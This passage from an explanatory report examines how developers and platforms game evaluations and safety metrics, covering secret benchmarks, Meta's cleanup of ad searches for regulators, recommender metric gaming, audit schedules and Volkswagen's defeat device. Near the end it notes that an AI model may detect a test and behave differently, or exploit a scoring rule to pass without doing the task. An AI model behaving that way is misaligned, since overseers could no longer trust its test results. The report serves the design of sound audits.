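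The N in the formula also represents how firmly the developer holds its starting beliefs. In the proof, those beliefs carry as much weight as N observations, so 20 new tasks barely change them. The theorem as stated gives them the weight of only one observation, which would make the limit 4B · m/(m + 1), already 2B after one task. A later proof in the paper's appendix uses the stronger beliefs, so the theorem's wording is probably a mistake. Still, the slow leak in the table depends partly on assuming that the developer's beliefs are hard to change. A company that takes the first published round as a good guide to the rest would adapt much faster.

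Developers can also train for a hidden test using only their scores, without seeing the questions. Someone who submits hundreds of versions of a model and keeps every change that raises the score will gradually fit the model to that test. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a remedy for machine-learning competitions. The operator reports a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, so competitors don't learn which changes produced small, lucky gains.

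Truong and colleagues' own remedy is for the evaluator to keep learning too. In each round it looks for tasks that it tests too little compared with their share of real use, and it moves a fraction ρ of its draws towards them. It might find them through incident reports, users' complaints or a systematic check of which languages and skills the test covers. The loss then stays below whichever is smaller, the leak term or

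(1 − ρ)^t · √(D₀/2) + ε,

where t is the number of rounds, D₀ measures how far the evaluator's first draws were from real use, and ε is the error that comes from imprecise corrections. With ρ at 0.1, the first part falls to 12 percent of its starting value after 20 rounds. The second part does not shrink with time, so an evaluator that is bad at finding its own gaps will never close them.

Truong and colleagues call finding these gaps the most demanding requirement, and they note that HELM, Stanford University's large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. They also give a formula for the best compromise between noise and leakage:

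k* = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ).

With scores from 0 to 1, σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the formula gives about two tasks per round. A score based on so few tasks would have an error of about 14 points out of 100, and a regulator would struggle to defend refusing a licence because of it. But the formula adds the variance of the score to the possible loss with equal weight, and a regulator need not value the two equally.

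### What simulated developers did

Truong and colleagues tested the theory on data from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark. They estimated eight underlying skills from the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions, then used those skills to build a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that needed none of four hidden skills. The simulated developer had a fixed total amount of ability to divide among all eight skills.

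Publishing more of the evaluator's tasks did not get the developer to work on the hidden skills. When the evaluator instead drew one task at random, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible model, and developers that knew of fewer skills did worse. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster with larger draws. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The experiment did not train a real model. It took the relations between skills from MMLU-Pro, but the simulated developer followed the theory's assumptions by design. The result therefore shows that the theorems work on a realistic set of skills, but it doesn't show that companies behave this way.

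A second simulation, by an overlapping team, is less encouraging. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) had language models play AI companies, their funders and a regulator, while the customers followed simple rules. They ran the simulation with 13 public benchmarks and again with all 13 private. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between its scores and the satisfaction of the customers it best matched. Keeping the benchmarks private narrowed this gap on ten of them but widened it on three. It widened on the clinical benchmark, for example, because the private version gave less credit for knowledge and more for reasoning. The companies were already strong at reasoning, so their scores rose although customers got nothing better.

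Dave and colleagues built that shift in credit into the simulation, and the pattern disappeared when the private tests gave each skill the same weight as the public tests had. They offer the finding as a hypothesis for others to test. It points to one way a secret test could fail without any gaming. The test may measure something slightly different from what its name suggests, and outsiders cannot check.

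In the same simulation, secrecy brought most scores closer to what customers experienced but hardly changed what developers built. In the runs where fixed rules also governed the companies, 93 to 96 percent of the change in the gap came from the different marking. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, secrecy had no detectable effect on what the companies could do. The simulation hid the marking weights and did not draw tasks at random, so it doesn't refute *Strategic Evaluation*, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer facing a secret test will train more broadly.

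### Secret questions and a public purpose

In their earlier paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. Content covers the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking an answer and the way the marks combine into a score. Design covers the quality the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures that quality. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly distinguishes publishing test items, which can speed up gaming, from publishing procedures, which can make the tester more accountable without exposing questions still in use.

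The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms on photographs it keeps secret, often even after the test is over. Any company may submit an algorithm, and NIST runs all of them on the same photographs under the same conditions. It publishes its protocols and results, including how often each algorithm wrongly matches photographs of two different people and how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person. It has also reported how results differ between demographic groups. Truong and colleagues call NIST's testing the gold standard for face recognition, but they rely largely on NIST's own descriptions and don't estimate how much gaming the secrecy has prevented.

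Publishing the design seems to conflict with *Strategic Evaluation*. If NIST announces that it will test recognition of people in masks, companies will train their algorithms on masked faces. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) raises the same problem for language models. Developers can train on any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark, and some platforms are used for both benchmarks and training. A developer's training tasks may therefore closely resemble the held-out ones, and a high score may not carry over to real work.

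The conflict is smaller than it looks, because secrecy has no value in itself under the theory. The loss is smallest when the developer expects the test to match real use, and an evaluator can encourage that expectation by publishing a broad scope and choosing test items from it unpredictably. Schools do this when they publish a syllabus but not the exam. The syllabus must be much wider than any one exam, and the exams must cover all of it over the years, or pupils will learn which chapters to skip.

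### Who can see the questions

NIST can keep its photographs secret because the companies send their software to NIST. Leading AI developers generally keep the model on their own computers instead, and the evaluator sends it questions over an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses. The developer therefore receives every question in readable form. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving an unencrypted copy of a frontier model to protect a benchmark.

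A test kept secret from the public may still be visible to the company being tested. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American university admission test. A student forgets most of the questions after taking the SAT, but a company can log them all and use them in training.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators want to protect their tests from developers, and developers want to protect their models and training methods from evaluators. But an evaluator may need the training data to interpret a score, and a developer may want to watch the test to make sure the evaluator stays within agreed limits. Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for secure evaluation protect only the developer. One, for example, requires the developer to read and approve all of the evaluator's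 code.

Some developers offer not to keep customers' data. Bucknall and colleagues could not tell whether outside evaluators get this arrangement, or whether anyone could verify that a developer honours it. As a precaution, the operators of ARC-AGI, a test made up of visual puzzles, ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully private set away from the company's API.

Contracts can make such promises more precise. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer's screen, sets terms for running its private test on outside models. Whoever runs the model must agree to use the questions and answers only for the requested evaluation. The operator may not train on them, mine them for data or have staff read them, and may keep them only in the temporary logs that the service needs to run. Without an adequate guarantee, the evaluator should not run the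 test. The terms also require separate reporting of public and private scores, so that readers can compare them. If the two sets are equally difficult and a model scores 90 on the public one and 70 on the private one, readers have reason to suspect that its developer trained for the public set.

*Double Blind Evals* objects that all such arrangements rest on trust, and that even an honest company can accidentally include logged questions in a later training run. Canary strings, which are long random sequences that a benchmark's makers put in every file, help with accidents. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete whatever contains it, and a model that can recite the string was almost certainly trained on the files. But developers have to choose to filter, and people can easily copy a question without the string. A model that cannot recite the string may still have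 trained on the questions.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss ways to rely less on trust. A neutral intermediary could run the test and tell each side only what it needs to know, if developers were willing to give up that much control. Secure areas on computer chips could keep the model hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from the developer, but an early demonstration revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic way to guarantee that an API's operator keeps no log. For now, an evaluator who tests a closed model through its developer's API should treat the questions as partly exposed and replace them regularly.

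### Tests that get harder as they go

Having experts write replacement questions is expensive, so some researchers use AI systems instead. *AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes a system that breaks a regulation into single rules and writes several questions for each, including attempts to trick the model into breaking the rule. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, judges the answers. The system then writes new questions aimed at the weaknesses found in the tested model's answers. GPT-5's pass rate on questions drawn from the EU's AI Act fell from 72.50 to 36.36 percent over successive rounds.

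The fall in GPT-5's score is not evidence that gaming had inflated the earlier one. The system wrote the first round's questions for this evaluation, so GPT-5 is very unlikely to have trained on them. The later questions were also harder by design. A teacher who finds that a pupil is weak at fractions and then asks mostly about fractions will record lower marks whether or not the pupil crammed for the exam. To detect gaming, an evaluator would have to compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones of the same kind and difficulty.

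It is also unclear how much of the fall came from the aiming. When Wang and colleagues switched off the part that learns from failures, which they say reduces the system to a static audit, GPT-5 passed 48.60 percent. By that comparison, the aiming accounts for only 12 of the 36 points, and they do not explain why GPT-5 scored so much lower in the static audit than in the first round. Neither figure is a legal finding. Wang and colleagues describe the system as a preliminary tool, and when they checked its judgements of the AI Act questions, it agreed with human reviewers about 88 percent of the time.

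AgenticEval can easily produce fresh questions that a developer cannot have seen. Its targeted questions are better for finding faults than for deciding which models pass, because each model gets a different test. A certifier could use the targeted questions to tell a company what to fix, and give every model the same set of fresh questions to decide which ones pass.

### Can outsiders trust a test they cannot see?

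Secrecy also makes faulty tests harder to find. OpenAI's engineers discovered that many SWE-bench Verified tasks had faulty tests because they could read the tests themselves. If the benchmark had been private, outsiders would have had only the scores, and the faults might have lasted much longer.

Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy for this reason. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply the lesson to openness about AI. They grant that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to secrecy as the main defence because it gives a false sense of safety and keeps out the people who would have found the flaws.

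This argument does not count against every secret test. Kerckhoffs still wanted the key to be secret and easy to change. In a review, the questions can serve as the key while the method is public. A review fails Kerckhoffs' standard only if it would stop working once a developer learned how the evaluator writes questions. An evaluator with one fixed set of 200 questions is in roughly that position.

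Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could inspect evaluators on the public's behalf. They also report that secrecy can limit what evaluators find. After an outside group, now called METR, tested one of Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, Anthropic said it could have helped the group find more if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues think that giving evaluators deeper access to the model would bring much of the same benefit and leave them more independent.

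A benchmark can also be secret from everyone except one of the companies it ranks. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for o3. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

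There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but a company that promises not to train on the problems could still use them to pick the best-scoring of several versions. *GUIGuard-Bench* has stricter wording that would rule this out, because it limits the questions to the requested evaluation. *Strategic Evaluation* cites OpenAI's investment in FrontierMath as a sign that developers are well informed about what matters. But in the paper's game, a random draw helps because the developer knows a lot about the world's tasks and little about the evaluator's. A developer that has the evaluator's problems is in the opposite position. Because its rivals don't have them, its ranking is less informative than if everyone had seen the problems.

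### Fairness and the bank stress tests

Companies under review also argue that nobody should lose a licence or a market over a standard they were not allowed to see. American banks have argued this for years. The Federal Reserve regularly estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and the estimate helps to determine how much capital the bank must hold. The Fed published the recession scenarios and much about its models, but not the complete models it used to calculate losses. It feared that banks would otherwise shift into assets for which the models estimated low losses, without becoming any safer, and that their holdings would become more alike.

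Banks objected that they could not see the models that affected their legal obligations, and so could not contest errors in them. Trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite public comment on them. Gaming remained a concern, but the Fed now judged that openness was worth the risk.

The comparison with AI is closest for marking rules and pass marks. A bank that has the complete loss model can calculate which assets will look safest, while a developer that knows how answers are marked, but not which questions are coming, has much less to work with. The banks' complaint is therefore a stronger argument for publishing a review's rules than for publishing its questions. It also counts against part of the proposal by Truong and colleagues, which would hide scoring thresholds as well as questions. A company needs to know what counts as passing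 when a certificate decides whether it may sell its product, though hidden thresholds may suit a research leaderboard.

The Fed also had a protection against gaming that did not depend on secret models. It tested the balance sheets that banks held on a set date and published that year's scenarios afterwards, so banks could not rearrange their holdings in response. An AI reviewer could likewise draw the questions only after the developer has handed over or irrevocably identified the final version of its model. Once the result is in, the reviewer could show the developer which questions the model failed and let the developer challenge any faulty ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends protecting the criteria against gaming while giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions.

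The reviewer cannot use those questions again, so fairness of this kind requires new ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that replacing them becomes more difficult as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are still hard for the best models.

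## How can a company report a better safety metric while the harm stays the same?

A reviewer who writes the test questions decides what to measure, but once a product is in use, regulators depend more on figures that the company supplies or can influence, such as the share of complaints it resolved within a day. The company can clean up the places where the regulator looks, show a harmful post in a version that the detector misses, or choose the definition, timing and sample for its own report. Any of these can improve the figure while people see about as much harmful material as before.

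### The searches that regulators ran

In December 2025, Reuters published an investigation of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that drew on four years of internal documents. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints it. In 2024, fraudulent investment advertisements and AI-made celebrity endorsements upset Japanese regulators, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost it up to 4.8 percent of its revenue.

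Meta runs a public, searchable database of its ads called the Ad Library. Its staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams. The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months, one memo reported that they had found fewer than 100 in a week, "hitting 0 for the last 4 days of the sprint". A Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not impose the rule, though Reuters did not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason.

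The documents describe the work as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta then built lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for. It also changed its ad library to show only active ads by default, so searches no longer return ads that Meta has already blocked. That is a reasonable default, but a regulator who counted the results before and after would see a drop even if the number of scams had stayed the same. Meta's systems also began to recheck every ad that came up in a search, but not the rest.

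Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, because Meta also removes them from its platforms, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50 percent in a year.

Stone is right that the deletions were real, so this case differs from one in which a company invents its figures. His inference that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform is weaker. The real numbers are not public, but suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads in a country and the regulator's usual searches find 500 of them. If staff remove 90 percent of the scam ads without regard to those searches, the search results should also shrink by about 90 percent. If staff delete exactly the 500, the search results fall by 100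 percent, but the number of scam ads on the platform falls by only 5 percent. The searches could be a fair sample of the platform only as long as Meta did not use them to decide what to delete. The deletions were gaming to the extent that the search results improved more than the platform did.

The fall in users' reports is better evidence in Meta's favor, because users come across ads during ordinary use rather than through a regulator's list of keywords. But it is still Meta's own figure, and it depends on how easily users can report a scam.

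European regulators have since criticised Meta on that point. In December 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that the Commission found millions of scam ads with billions of views in the EU, and said Meta had not given users adequate tools to report them. The Commission also said the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk reports (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). Meta rejects the findings, and the Commission has not made a final decision.

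Stone answered that Meta had taken down more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). A regulator can't work out from either number how many scam ads people saw. Removing 90 of 100 scam ads gives the same count as removing 90 of 900, and the count can rise simply because scammers post more. The 92 percent is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it excludes the ads Meta missed. To assess harm, a regulator needs an estimate of the scam ads that remain, for instance from a random sample of the ads people saw.

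### Two versions of the same post

Measuring what people see is better than counting removals, but a company may be able to game that measure too. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study how this could happen with recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test such systems. It names gaming as a major risk, but it is referring to users who manipulate the rankings. Burnat and Davidson ask what happens when the platform manipulates the metric.

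A platform often has several versions of the same content, with different captions, thumbnails, wordings or automatic summaries. Suppose a detector gives each version a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that it looks more harmful. The regulator's metric is the average score of everything the platform recommends. If x_v is the share of recommendations that go to version v, and m(v) is that version's score, the metric is

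M(x) = the sum of x_v · m(v) over all versions.

Suppose a video promotes a dangerous diet. The detector scores it 0.9 with a blunt caption and 0.2 with a vague one, though the video is equally harmful either way. The platform gives 30 percent of its recommendations to this video and the rest to harmless posts that score 0. The metric is the average score across recommendations, so it falls from 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 with the blunt caption to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 with the vague one. If the regulator accepts anything up to 0.10, the platform goes from failing to passing while just as many people watch the video. It could even raise the video's share to 50 percent and still pass, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

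Nobody at the company has to plan this. If engineers tune a recommender to keep people watching while the score stays under the limit, it may come to favour vague captions because they add less to the score. The example is plausible because hate-speech detectors are inconsistent. HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 test cases, has shown that they often react to the choice of a keyword or to a spelling.

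To fix this, Burnat and Davidson group equivalent versions into classes and give every version the highest score in its class. They call the result the semantic envelope. Both captions now score 0.9, so the metric is 0.27 whichever one the platform uses. To lower the metric to 0.10, the platform has to cut the video's share of recommendations to about 11 percent.

| Score given to each version | Metric with the blunt caption | Metric with the vague caption | Largest share for the video at a limit of 0.10 |
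|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 0.27 | 0.06 | 50% |
| The average in its class (0.55) | 0.165 | 0.165 | 18% |
| The highest in its class (0.9) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 11% |

Scoring by the class average also makes swapping versions pointless, but it lowers the score of a version the detector has already recognised as dangerous. Burnat and Davidson prove that the class maximum raises scores the least of any rule that treats equivalent versions alike and never lowers a score. Any such rule must give the blunt version at least 0.9, so it must give the vague version the same score.

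The platform gains nothing by changing captions, even if it knows the classes, the scores and the limit in advance, so this protection does not depend on secrecy.

The rule may penalize harmless posts, though. Detectors make mistakes, and the highest of many scores is likely to include a large error. A harmless post with 27 versions could therefore get a high score because the detector scored one of them wrongly. The simulations in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* could not reveal this problem, because their harmless posts either had a single version or received uniformly low scores.

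Those simulations used 500 randomly generated catalogues of content. In each, a simulated platform chose the recommendations that benefited it most while keeping the metric at or below 0.20. When every version had its own score, the platform recommended only harmful posts. Harmful posts made up an average of 26.6 percent of recommendations with class averages and 11.6 percent with class maximums. The platform's benefit fell from 0.887 to 0.684, so a real company would have reason to resist the change.

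The contrast is this stark partly because Burnat and Davidson gave every harmful post in their catalogues a low-scoring version that was just as harmful and slightly more profitable. In another test, which used classes from HateCheck with invented scores and benefits, harmful exposure fell from 47.2 to 17.2 percent. They did not study a real platform's recommendations, and they present no case in which a platform swapped versions to lower a score. They prove that the weakness exists wherever equivalent harmful versions get different scores, but how often companies use it is unknown.

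### How much harm can a passing score hide?

A regulator also wants to know what a passing score guarantees. Burnat and Davidson derive an upper limit that holds however the platform divides its recommendations:

H ≤ M / α + η.

H is the true share of recommendations that go to harmful content, and M is the metric calculated with class maximums. To find α, the auditor takes the highest score in each class labelled harmful and picks the lowest of these. α measures how well the detector recognises the harmful class it is worst at. η is an upper limit on the share of recommendations that could go to versions whose true harmfulness differs from their class's label.

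In the diet video example, α is 0.9 and η is 0, so a metric of 0.27 gives a limit of 0.27 / 0.9 = 30 percent, which is exactly the true share of harmful recommendations. Usually the limit will be higher than the true share, because harmless posts also get scores above zero. In one of Burnat and Davidson's hand-built catalogues, α was 0.85 and the platform was allowed a metric of 0.20, which guaranteed that no more than 23.5 percent of recommendations were harmful. The platform that maximised its own benefit reached only 7.4 percent, because the harmless posts it recommended used up about two-thirds of its allowance.

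The guarantee depends on the detector. Suppose the detector gives no version of some harmful class a score above 0.05. With a metric of 0.20, the limit is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, or 400 percent, which rules out nothing. Taking the maximum score across versions doesn't help when every version scores low, so a platform that can produce such a class defeats the metric. Burnat and Davidson advise auditors to publish the highest score for each harmful class, and to report a class that the detector barely detects as uncertified instead of hiding it in an overall figure.

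### When the classes are wrong

Everything above assumes that someone has grouped the versions correctly. Burnat and Davidson want the auditor to publish the grouping rule before the platform acts. The rule lists the kinds of change that may connect two versions, such as a paraphrase or a new caption, and the features that must stay the same, such as the target of an insult. People then judge each proposed pair, and the auditor connects the pairs that reach a set level of confidence.

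If an auditor draws the classes too narrowly, a company can again lower the metric by rewording a caption. When the blunt and vague captions are in separate classes, the vague version keeps its score of 0.2 and the metric falls back to 0.06. The formula still holds because α also falls to 0.2, and 0.06 / 0.2 is still 30 percent. But a limit of 0.10 on the metric again allows the video to make up half of all recommendations. A lower metric after regrouping therefore doesn't show that the platform is safer, and the auditor has to publish the new α with it.

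Drawing the classes too broadly can be worse. The method joins versions in chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three share a class, even if nobody would call A and C equivalent. Suppose a class labelled harmless has 50 versions, one of which is harmful. The labels are 98 percent accurate, but the platform can direct all its recommendations to the mislabelled version. Everything it shows is then harmful, while the metric may stay low. The only safe value for η is 1, at which the guarantee offers no protection.

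For this reason Burnat and Davidson refuse to let an auditor derive η from an average rate of agreement between human reviewers. The auditor must check every version, or establish an error rate that holds for each version separately. That is a great deal of work on a platform with millions of posts. (The opposite mistake, putting a news report that quotes a threat in the same class as the threat, leaves the guarantee intact but pushes the platform to show less news.)

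The proofs also leave out that a real company could create kinds of versions the published rule does not cover, which generative AI makes easy, or lobby over the rule itself. Burnat and Davidson sketch what lobbying might look like and conclude that a platform gains when the rule merges harmful versions with harmless ones, but not when it merges truly equivalent ones. An auditor should therefore be most suspicious of proposals to merge harmful and harmless versions. They suggest publishing results under both a strict and a lenient grouping, so that outsiders can see how much the results depend on the choice.

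### Choosing the definition, the timing and the sample

A company that reports regularly has more freedom than one that faces a single inspection, because it can decide what to count each time. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that follows one of five behaviours and reports a rate in each of twelve rounds. The rate could be the share of illegal posts that a platform removes within a day, where a higher figure looks better. Large platforms report every six months under the DSA, so twelve rounds would take them six years.

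| Behaviour | What the company does | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Reports the rate from two rounds earlier | Timing |
| Drift | Adds 5 percentage points to the true rate in every round | A fixed, favourable definition |
| Cherry-pick | Makes five estimates in each round and reports the highest | A choice between definitions |
| Attrition | Reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000 when the true rate is below 40 percent, and adds 5 points | The sample |
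| OffAuditDrift | Reports honestly in the rounds it expects an audit and adds 5 points in the others | The audit schedule |

Some of these methods don't require a false statement. A platform that reports how many complaints it handles "within a day" could start the clock when a user complains or when a moderator opens the complaint, and both readings are defensible. Cherry-picking means making several estimates and reporting the best one, much as a developer might submit many variants of a model to a leaderboard. On average, the best of five equally good estimates is 1.16 standard deviations too high. In the simulation, where the standard deviation was 4 points, that predicts a gain of 4.7 points, and the simulated company gained about 4.5.

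Delay helps a company only if its performance is getting worse. In the simulation the true rate moved up and down at random, so old figures were too low about as often as they were too high. A company whose rate fell by 2 points every round would overstate it by 4 points each time.

An internal Meta document suggests that the company saw an advantage in controlling how a standard is defined. The strategy document, from November 2024, proposed that Meta adopt advertiser verification voluntarily, partly because it could then "set our own definitions of verification" and introduce it in stages, according to Interaksyon's reprint. Meta later dropped the plan. The document contains no evidence that anyone misreported a figure.

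The benchmark is a simulation that is useful for comparing audit rules, but it cannot fill that gap in the evidence or estimate how common the five behaviours are. Burnat and Davidson chose its numbers so that the behaviours would have an effect, and did not fit them to any company's reports. They also left out what a company would gain by misreporting or lose by being caught, so the benchmark cannot show whether any of the behaviours would be worthwhile for a company. They cite an audit of the public database where platforms record their moderation decisions under the DSA. That audit found inconsistent reporting but could not establish whether it was intentional.

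### A gap that fits inside the tolerance

An auditor should not accuse a company of misreporting because of bad luck. An honest figure from a random sample of 100 cases will often miss the true rate by several points. The simulated auditor, who knows the true rate, therefore flags a report only if

|reported rate − true rate| > ε + 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

Here p is the reported rate, n is the number of cases in the report, and ε is any extra tolerance the regulator grants. With the factor 1.96, an honest random sample would break the rule about 5 percent of the time.

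Suppose a platform reports that it removed 40 percent of illegal posts within a day, when the true rate is 35 percent, and the regulator's tolerance, ε, is zero. With 1,000 cases, the allowed gap is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 1,000) ≈ 0.030. The actual gap is 0.05, so the auditor flags the report. If the platform leaves out 900 of those cases, the allowed gap rises to 1.96 × √(0.24 / 100) ≈ 0.096, and the same exaggeration passes. The auditor needs at least 369 cases to catch a 5-point gap at this reported rate. If the regulator sets ε at 0.05, the gap passes whatever the sample size.

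Auditing more often doesn't solve this, because the exaggeration stays within the tolerance every time. Burnat and Davidson prove that a company can evade any audit schedule fixed in advance if the auditor relies on this rule alone and the exaggeration lies between the two tolerances. The company exaggerates in a round the auditor skips, or shrinks its sample if the auditor skips none.

More audits also mean more false alarms. A company that reports honestly has a 5 percent chance of being flagged in each audited round, so its chance of at least one flag over four audits is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. In the simulation, between 16.5 and 19.5 percent of honest companies with four audits were flagged at least once. A wider tolerance for companies with several audits cut this to 6.5 percent or less but slowed detection. With an audit every third round, the auditor caught Cherry-pick in round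 4.2 on average instead of round 2.7.

### Minimum samples, escalation and private schedules

Burnat and Davidson compared five audit policies. Three fix the audited rounds in advance: a single audit, an audit every third round, and audits in four randomly drawn rounds that the auditor announces beforehand. Under the minimum-sample policy, the auditor checks every third round and also flags any report with fewer than 500 cases. Under escalation, the auditor plans only two audits. If the auditor finds a gap of more than 4 points, they check every later round.

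The table gives the average round of first detection (rounds are numbered 0 to 11) and the exposure left in unaudited rounds. Exposure is the number of cases in the report multiplied by the gap. A 5-point exaggeration about 1,000 cases adds 50 per round, or 400 over eight unaudited rounds.

| Audit policy | Drift | Attrition | OffAuditDrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | Round 5; 550 | Never; 54 | Never; 550 |
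| Every third round | Round 2; 400 | Never; 39 | Never; 400 |
| Four random rounds, announced | Round 1.3; 400 | Never; 40 | Never; 400 |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample | Round 2; 400 | Round 2; 39 | Never; 400 |
| Escalation | Round 4; 200 | Never; 20 | Never; 500 |

Only the minimum sample size requirement caught Attrition, and it did so at the first audit. But it would also flag an honest company that has only 100 cases to report, because a rule applied to a single report can't distinguish the two. Burnat and Davidson suggest tracking sample size over time, which seems sensible because auditors could then question a company whose count fell from 1,000 to 100 without flagging one that always had 100.

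The small exposure figures for Attrition are misleading on their own because they cover only the cases inside the report. Another 534 cases fell on people the company had left out, whichever policy the auditor used. An auditor who looked only at reported cases would conclude that Attrition was about a tenth as serious as Drift.

Harm can also move outside the area that a regulator measures without anyone misreporting it. Taiwan made platforms verify all advertisers, and its government says that investment scam ads fell by 96 percent, though it took other measures too. Meta's tests put the immediate effect of verification in the few places that require it at no more than 29 percent. According to the documents in Interaksyon's reprint, Meta's systems then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. Revenue moved with them, and according to one document, the same "would go for harm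 as well." Taiwan's figures could be accurate and still overstate how much harm verification prevented worldwide.

Escalation halved the exposure from Drift, from 400 to 200, because the auditor checked eight rounds instead of four. The auditor checked only two rounds for a company that gave no cause for suspicion. Escalation helped less against Attrition. The auditor saw the 5-point gap and checked more rounds, but could never formally flag the company because the gap stayed within the tolerance for a small sample. Escalation did worse against OffAuditDrift than an audit every third round. The company reported honestly in the two rounds it knew would be audited, so the auditor never became suspicious and left the other ten unchecked.

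No policy caught OffAuditDrift while the company knew the schedule, even when the auditor drew the rounds at random before announcing them. Random selection helps only when the company doesn't know what was selected, as with randomly chosen test questions. Burnat and Davidson therefore reran the random policy and kept the draw private. The audits caught a company that exaggerated in every round in all 30 runs, on average in round 1.3. They also caught a company that guessed which four rounds would be audited and reported honestly in those, again in all 30 runs but on average in round 2.1. To escape, that company would have had to guess all four rounds correctly, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of twelve.

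Meta could work out the Japanese regulators' search terms from the way people used its ad library, so it could predict what they would check. The regulators could have made this harder by varying the terms unpredictably or by drawing ads at random.

Being caught did not make the simulated companies more honest. Exposure from constant exaggeration was 400 under both public and private schedules, because the benchmark has no penalties and the company keeps exaggerating after it is caught. Exposure fell to 257 for the company that guessed when audits would happen, but only because it was programmed to report honestly in the rounds where it expected one. A private schedule's effect on a real company would depend on what the regulator does after finding a gap.

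## What if the system that was tested behaves differently in use?

Secret questions and unannounced audits help only if a system behaves the same way during the review as it does the rest of the time. Volkswagen's diesel cars remain the clearest case of a company deliberately making a product behave differently when tested.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators measured nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds, so that every model faced the same conditions. Volkswagen's engine software checked the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. When the readings fitted a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully, but it turned them down on the road.

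The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, helped expose this without looking for fraud. It expected American diesel cars to be fairly clean because American limits were strict, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three cars for the group and drove them on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's results made road driving in general an unlikely explanation, but the measurements could not show the actual cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted to the software in September 2015.

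The road test worked because it measured the same gases in the same units as the laboratory test, under conditions that the software did not identify as a test. AI reviewers seldom have either advantage, because safety has no single unit of measurement and a review usually looks different from ordinary use.

An AI system's test result can also mislead for three reasons. The developer may supply one version for the test and deploy another. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Or the model may exploit the scoring rule and pass without doing the task. Only the first necessarily involves a choice by the developer.

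### A different model under the same name

Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena. People found out because they could download the ordinary version and compare the two. But customers who use a model through an API get only its text and the name the provider gives the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could tell if the provider had switched to a cheaper model.

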